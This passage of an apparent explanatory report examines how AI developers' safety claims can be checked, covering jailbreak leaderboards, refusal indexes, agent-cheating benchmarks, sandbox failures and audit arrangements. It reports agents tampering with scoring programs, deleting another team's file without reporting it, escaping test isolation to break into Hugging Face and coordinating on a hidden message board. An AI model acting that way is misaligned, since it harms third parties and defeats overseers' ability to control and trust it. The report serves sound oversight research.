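| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably over $14,000 if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for every subject area, or $24 for cyber attacks alone |

A successful attack on Grok 4.5 cost $58. FAR.AI never found one against the two strongest models, including Claude Fable 5, so $14,000 is only a lower limit on the cost of breaking them. The difference in cost is therefore at least 240-fold.

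The prices are also based on an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, FAR.AI found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks when it added real expertise. The $58 price covers only the search for a jailbreak, and someone planning a chemical attack would still need materials and skill.

The three-quarters threshold also means that an attack that works on 70% of harmful requests doesn't count as universal, and someone who needs one dangerous answer may not need a universal attack. A model can therefore pass this test and still sometimes give harmful answers.

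FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which defines attacks that any frontier model should withstand. The standard relies entirely on defences that some developers already use, so no developer can object that it is technically out of reach. FAR.AI notes that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure. It suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, which seems sensible for a minimum. But because the standard is based on existing defences, it will leave out any kind of attack that every developer has neglected.

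### The tester's own position

FAR.AI describes itself as independent. Its announcement names no funder for the leaderboard and includes no reply from Google or xAI, so a buyer who relies on the ranking should ask about the funding and the companies' responses.

FAR.AI had already worked with the two winners, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 it found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Opus 4 and worked with both companies to reduce the risks, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). The following summer, newer models from both companies held up in FAR.AI's tests. The repairs may have worked, but both companies had also had practice against this tester, which may help them less against attackers who use other methods.

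The leaderboard's July results also cover older models. Google and xAI have since released newer ones, and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, includes some of Google's newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November, 5.7% of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded against Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the figures were 6.2% and 2.9%. These gaps are far smaller than those FAR.AI found. Google may have improved its safeguards, but this comparison can't settle that because Gray Swan measured how often a single attempt succeeds, while FAR.AI measured the price of a reusable attack.

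A low attack success rate for a single attempt can also mislead, because attackers can try again. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests may fail every time and a patient attacker learns from each refusal.

Test results depend a lot on who the attackers are. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. A company that tests its chatbot with a few ordinary employees could easily find nothing wrong.

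### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index on 1 December. The index combines five evaluations that give models harmful requests and harmless ones on the same kinds of subject. The score is an average of how often a model refuses the harmful requests and how often it answers the harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The harmless requests are included because a test that counted only refusals would give full marks to a useless model that refused every question.

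The choice of weight can decide the ranking. Take two invented models:

| | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Score if refusals count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 70% | 89 |
| Model B | 95% | 98% | 96 |

Model A scores higher on refusals alone, but in a simple weighted average it leads only if refusals count more than seven times as much as harmless answers. A hospital might well prefer Model B, since its staff have good reasons to ask about poisons and infections, while someone worried about biological weapons might prefer Model A.

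Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without separate safety filters, because someone who wanted to misuse such a model could do the same. The score may therefore understate the protection a company gets when it buys an open-weight model as a service with good filters.

The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis chose them with help from industry partners, including Nvidia and Microsoft, which develop AI models themselves. It left bias, manipulation and harmful actions by agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using software) for later. Readers therefore can't tell from a high score whether an agent might delete the wrong files.

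MLCommons, another benchmark publisher, warns in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that a good grade means a system looks no riskier than a reference group of available models, "not that it is risk free". The benchmark tests single prompts rather than long conversations.

### One model, several rankings

Gray Swan launched its tracker on the same day as the Safety Index. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

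The cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in one out of five runs in a single scenario and never in the other 24. Faisal's statement that Astra cheated "in just 0.8% of scenarios" cannot be literally correct, because 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of a scenario.

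Small differences in scores mean little because there are so few scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, for example, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is large enough to be meaningful.

Google's newest models did worse than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models on cheating, but they were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Training a model to ignore an attacker's instructions therefore doesn't necessarily make it do its own task honestly.

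GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's testing for its July leaderboard. That same month, running without its usual safeguards, it took part in a break-in at an outside company during one of OpenAI's own tests. Both can be true because FAR.AI tested whether a person could get the model to help with an attack, while the agents in OpenAI's test attacked the company without being asked to.

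| Test | What earns a good result | What the model might still do |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | No universal jailbreak, or only an expensive one | Refuse harmless questions, or give an occasional harmful answer |
| Artificial Analysis' index | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | Give in to a cleverer attack, or do damage as an agent |
| Gray Swan's cheating test | Finishing ordinary tasks without cheating | Help a user who asks for something dangerous |

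A buyer should pick a test that could disprove the specific claim being made. "Our model refuses to help with weapons" and "our agent stays within its task" need different tests, and averaging the results would make it harder to judge either claim.

Faisal reports that Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers and is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, but pays for its public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest. Gray Swan is also a partner in Artificial Analysis' project, and the two use nearly the same five categories for general risks. Their tests are separate, however, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence than agreement between two ratings based on the same system card.

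### Moonshot's claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro

Some claims are about what a model is able to do, whether or not it would refuse. The Next Web reported in October 2026 (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*) that the Chinese developer Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

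Several accurate summaries of these numbers are possible:

- The removal cut the score by 9.5 percentage points, or about a tenth.
- It doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.
- The new model still scores about two and a half times as high as the old one.
- Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points over the old model's. It rose by 48 instead, so the removal took away about a sixth of the increase.

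Moonshot could truthfully advertise the doubled failure rate, and a critic could truthfully quote the comparison with the old model. The 81% figure matters most to someone who wants to know whether the model could help an attacker.

The claim is better than most because Moonshot published a before-and-after comparison that includes an unflattering number. If the numbers are right, they are evidence that removing the material had some effect on this test. The strength of that evidence depends partly on the number of tasks. With 200 separate tasks, the margin of error on the 9.5-point difference would be about 7 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. With 50 tasks, it would be about 14 points, and the difference could easily be luck. If both versions tried the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison would be more precise. The two versions would also have to differ only in the removed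 material, since another change in training could otherwise have lowered the score.

The result doesn't show that Moonshot removed all the cyberattack material, or that the model has lost the skills an attacker needs most. A model can work out attacks from ordinary programming knowledge, which Moonshot could hardly remove without ruining the model as a programming tool. Sebastian Raschka's article *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* says Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. Someone with those weights could train the model on the missing material.

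An outside tester could check the 81% figure well enough by giving the published model a different hacking test, with tasks Moonshot hadn't seen. To confirm the 9.5-point drop, the tester would also need the version trained with the removed material.

### Isolated tests that were not isolated

Incidents can expose missing controls that nobody thought to check for. In 2026, they exposed gaps in how several developers isolated their own tests. Developers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure how well it can hack, so they rely on isolation to keep it away from real systems.

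In July, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI still states in a heading of its technical report on the incident that such tests "were conducted in a secure environment". That claim had some basis, since network controls existed and blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July. The agent then got around them through a flaw in another piece of software. OpenAI could truthfully have said that it had installed network controls, even though they didn't cover every route out.

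OpenAI could also have truthfully answered yes throughout the incident if a survey had asked whether it monitored its agents, but the monitoring did not prevent them from breaking into Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected software offline, made repairs, and restarted its hacking tests two days later. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until 20 July.

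In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

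Their report is only a limited check on OpenAI's account. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. OpenAI's response to the incident was out of scope, and the researchers didn't see the company's own report before publication. Wijk and colleagues also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

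Anthropic's isolation failed more simply. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left a connection open, as TechSpot reported. A break-in revealed that the control was missing rather than weak. CNN and The Indian Express later reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents.

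These failures are strong evidence against claims that test environments were isolated, but weaker evidence about customer products, because the models ran without their normal safeguards. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise systems in this hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI made this measurement itself after the event, and the result doesn't apply to models that only its staff use. The model behind most of the break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no public leaderboard would have included it.

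Researchers told Axios that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

### Why incident counts mislead

A developer's incident count depends on how hard it looks for incidents and how much it publishes, as well as on how often its controls fail, so ranking developers by this count can be misleading.

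Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked a random 10,000 of those runs, it would have had about a two in three chance of finding no incidents, and could then have truthfully reported that it knew of none.

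The chance that Claude will attack a real system when it can reach one could be much higher than one in 23,500, because many of the runs may have had no open internet connection. The right estimate would use only the runs in which the model could have reached the internet.

Incident counts also depend on what people include. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counted three major incidents of agents evading containment, one of them in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the model in that test "had been deliberately given internet access". The model behaved badly, but it didn't get through a barrier to reach the internet, so the case belongs in a count of harmful actions by agents and not in a count of failed isolation.

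Companies can also reclassify incidents they have already disclosed. The Decoder reported that Anthropic at first classed its incidents as operational errors, not as failures of alignment (the effort to make models act as their developers intend). By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident and judged the models' behaviour misaligned. A count of Anthropic's alignment failures would have risen from zero in July to four in September, mostly because the company reclassified earlier incidents.

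Disclosure can also come late. Another incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, became public in September, so anyone who compared developers in August would have left it out. Moody wrote that OpenAI seemed to have known about it for many months.

If a table lists four incidents for one developer and none for another, the first developer may have worse controls or may have looked harder for incidents. To tell which, a reader needs to know how many runs each developer reviewed, how it chose them, and whether it promised to publish what it found. It also helps to know who first noticed each incident. Hugging Face discovered the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and a victim with weaker monitoring might never have noticed.

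## What verification would require

Hugging Face noticed the July break-in because it was the victim. Verification means deliberately looking for such failures. It requires someone independent with enough access to discover if a claim is false. Raters are independent, but they mostly read what developers choose to publish. Outside testers can attack a model but may not see how the company runs it.

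### Six conditions

1. The claim has to be precise enough to be false. Anthropic's framework once said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, and nothing it did could have violated that sentence. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest naming the conditions that would oblige a developer to consult experts.
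2. The checker needs access to the systems and records that could show the claim false. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.
3. The checker must be competent and independent. An accountant may not recognise dangerous behaviour in a model, and an AI expert may not notice that a company has tidied up its records. Neither should lose work for reporting bad news.
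4. Someone has to repeat the check as the system changes. A company can alter a chatbot's behaviour without touching the model, for example by loosening a filter or connecting a new tool. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.
5. The checker has to publish the result, including what it could not examine.
6. A false statement has to cost the company something.

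The order matters because access doesn't help verify a claim that is too vague to test, and even a large fine won't deter lies if they are never discovered.

### Checking that insiders can't steal a model

Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen, so theft is a real risk. The claim "our model weights are protected against theft by insiders" is hard to verify because "insiders" might leave out contractors and "protected" might mean only that a policy exists. An auditor could check a more specific version: "No one person, including contractors and administrators, can copy the weights of any of our frontier models out of our secure systems, and any attempt raises an alert within an hour."

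Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer might use, from organisation charts to tests of live systems. To verify this claim, an auditor would need roughly the following evidence.

| | What the auditor needs | What could show the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Records | A list of every copy of the weights, including backups, test versions and copies in customers' data centres | A copy outside the secure systems |
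| Records | A list of every person and program able to read the weights, and the staff list | Access for someone who has left or changed jobs |
| Records | Logs of reads, copies and large outgoing transfers | A transfer that nobody approved, or a gap in the logs |
| Records | Past alerts, incident reports and approved exceptions | A rule that staff routinely get around |
| Interviews | Administrators and the head of security | One person who can both copy files and switch off the logs |
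| Interviews | Researchers who use the weights every day | Shared passwords or unofficial copies |
| Tests | A tester with a researcher's account tries to copy out a dummy file as large as the weights | The file gets out, or no alert follows |
| Tests | A tester with an administrator's account tries the same thing | One trusted person can defeat the control |

A sample is a poor way to check this claim because it could easily miss the one account a thief needs. The auditor should use software to compare the whole access list with the staff list.

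The list of copies is the hardest item to check, because testing the known copies can't reveal an unknown one. The auditor would want storage and network records from the company's cloud provider as well as the company's own inventory.

The auditor should also choose whom to interview. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation, want to protect their pay or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. They recommend private interviews and strong protection for whistleblowers.

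If the tests found nothing, the testers might honestly conclude: "In September, we found no way for one person to copy the weights from the four storage systems on the company's list. We did not test whether two administrators could do so together." This claim is much narrower than "protected against theft by insiders", but a customer or regulator could rely on it.

### The arrangements now available

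In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning each commitment into controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no. For example, they turn a promise to keep the safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release into five controls, including two designated staff to monitor it and a quarterly threat review.

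A developer with a weak framework could pass such a review, because the review doesn't judge whether the framework is good enough. Reviews also vary widely in depth. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm reads high-level documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the developer announces that a review took place. In the "comprehensive" version, accountants and AI experts also study logs, interview staff and test systems, and the public gets a summary report. A developer could call either one "an independent review of our safety framework", so the claim is hard to assess without knowing which kind of review took place.

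Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead. A company may protect its public chatbot well while running a riskier internal tool with wider permissions. At the lowest of their four assurance levels, auditors mainly test a model through the kind of connection customers use, but can turn off the model's filters. At the second level, they also see samples of training logs and records of decisions, and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

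METR has done some of the most thorough reviews. Since 2025, it has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the August report's conclusion that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed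 an early warning threshold.

Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the important evidence it was not allowed to discuss. But it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't choose between them without seeing it.

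In autumn 2026, developers began letting evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But a company without a veto can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion, as Anthropic's redactions show.

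OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access, but the pilot that followed in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI chose four organisations and gives each the access its evaluation needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase, so the pledge seems unfulfilled rather than broken.

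The pilot contains some unusually checkable claims. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. One claim it will assess is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", which a single documented attempt would refute.

The publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are mixed. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. That is better than the terms in June, when METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo Research can publish what an employee tells it about a problem only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Apollo Research may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers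 can at least know that a gap exists.

Another of the four embedded evaluators, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This may make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an independent check of the company's claims.

Government institutes don't need developers' fees, but they are less independent than that suggests if they depend on a developer for both access to its models and publication of their findings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given testers, including the US and UK institutes, early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. But it promised to report testers' findings in its system cards only "where possible and relevant".

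| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | From high-level documents to live systems | Company usually chooses and pays | From nothing to a detailed report |
| Frontier AI audit | Grows with each assurance level | Rules grow stricter; outside funding from the third level | Summary or redacted report for the public, full report for the board |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Private versions and other confidential material | Non-profit, working by agreement with the company | METR's conclusions, with company redactions that METR may disclose |
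| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Non-profit; company has no veto | METR publishes its findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, data, records and staff | Outside organisation that OpenAI selected | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| Government institutes | Early and final models, by agreement | Public funding | Partly through developers' system cards |

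### Who pays the auditor

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, states that evaluators should not take payment that depends on their findings, belong to frontier developers, or do other significant business with them. These rules are sensible, but an evaluator on a fixed fee still knows that the developer can hire someone else next time.

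The best evidence on this problem comes from polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions and chose and paid the auditors themselves. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened under rules that looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

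Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They left 240 plants under the usual rules and randomly assigned 233 to a system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These visits are called back-checks.
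- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The table shows the share of pollution readings within the legal limit, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
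| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as dust and soot, while back-checks found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously low.

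Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one. This suggests the main problem was the auditors' incentives rather than a few dishonest firms.

The plants responded too, and their average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest audit.

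Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests this change helped, but they didn't randomise its timing. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

Some of the lesson probably applies to AI, because frontier developers usually choose their own evaluators. The Gujarat case shows that the threat of losing a licence may not be enough to keep auditors honest. The same pressure to please the client exists in the market for SOC 2 reports, where the allegations against Delve involved audit firms signing conclusions they had not tested.

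But Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so random assignment was easy. There are only about a dozen frontier developers and few organisations able to assess them. Pollution also has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, whereas METR and Anthropic could look at the same evidence in good faith and still disagree about whether a model had crossed a warning threshold.

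Back-checks would be the easiest part to copy. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests on the same version of the model, without the first team knowing which ones. Central payment would also be possible if developers paid into a fund they didn't control. Brundage and colleagues require, at their third level, that the money come from a source other than the audited company.

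Funding for independent evaluation currently depends on private deals. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding it. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so anyone relying on its findings should ask how much other business it does with Anthropic.

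### What the law requires

| Law | When it applies | Who can check | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | The attorney general enforces it, but it requires no outside audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
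| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | The European Commission, which can demand documents and evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements also covers what large developers say about following their own frameworks, but it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and these employees may be the attorney general's best chance of learning that a published statement is false.

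The EU gives its regulator much more power to check. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can require access to it. It can also fine a developer for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests, although that provision doesn't cover the developer's public statements.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to using independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

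The laws also differ in the risks they cover. Brundage and colleagues judge that the two state laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and don't cover harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They judge that the EU code fully covers the first three and partly covers the fourth.

The chance of getting caught matters more than the size of the fines. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of revenue. If a false statement had a 10% chance of being discovered, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, less than the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate for an audit at their lowest level. A developer that considered only fines would therefore save money by making the false statement instead of paying for the audit, though it would also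 risk further lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

### Secrecy, cost and the shortage of auditors

Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders access, because an auditor who learns how a company protects its model weights also learns where the protection is weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, although that count isn't limited to incidents caused by reviewers.

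Other industries manage the risk of leaks by having auditors read documents in a supervised room, logging every file they open, and giving each auditor only part of the material. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms. The need for secrecy is therefore a weak reason to refuse auditors confidential access, though it is a stronger reason not to publish everything they see.

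A workable compromise is to give the full report to the board and perhaps a regulator, publish a shorter version, and let the auditor say whether the missing parts matter. METR already does something like this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can rely more on that report than on one that omits most of the key evidence.

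Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at the second level might cost $1 million or more, and one at either of the top two levels several million dollars a year. Under their joint plan, Anthropic and Accenture would each invest an average of at least $200 million a year. Small developers might struggle, though, because some costs don't depend on company size. Staff time may be scarcer than money, since the people who can answer an auditor's questions are often the ones building the safeguards.

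The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms high on compliance work and low on AI expertise, and AI evaluators low on compliance work and high on AI expertise. They suggest joint teams, which would help with skills but make it less clear who is responsible for a mistake. Even the experts lack settled methods. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports widespread questions about the field's science and independence. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

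Rushing to train more auditors could make things worse. A careless review that wrongly clears a company may do more harm than no review, because customers and regulators may stop scrutinizing the company. A few thorough audits of the riskiest systems would be better than a quick audit of every chatbot.

### Proving that a process was run

Technical methods could let an auditor check some claims without seeing the company's secrets. Suppose a developer says that its released model passed a certain safety test. The check could work like this:

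1. The auditor and the developer agree on the test program. A computer calculates a fingerprint of the program and another of the model's weights. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. A protected part of a chip, called a secure enclave, runs the test. The developer can't see the auditor's questions, and the auditor can't copy the weights.
3. The chip signs a record that links the two fingerprints to the result.
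4. The auditor later checks that the model serving customers has the same fingerprint as the one that passed.

Parts of this already work. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried out software that the group OpenMined made for such tests, running it in secure enclaves on Nvidia chips. As of January 2026, they had used it only on small systems that weren't serving customers.

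A signed record shows that a particular program ran on a particular model and gave a particular result, provided the chip itself is sound, but not that the test was any good. A model could also pass because it recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

Auditors also cannot use the record to find a second model that the company never mentioned. To do that, they would have to account for how the company used its computing power. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and can explain 97% of their use over 90 days. The unexplained 3% equals 3,000 chips running non-stop for all 90 days, which could be ordinary waste or a substantial hidden project.

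Brundage and colleagues say that this kind of accounting is technically difficult and that, at the lower levels, auditors will probably have to trust the company's figures. For the highest level, they propose taking some chips apart to look for tampering, making surprise visits to data centres and paying whistleblowers who report hidden computing power. An employee may know about chips that don't appear in the company's records.
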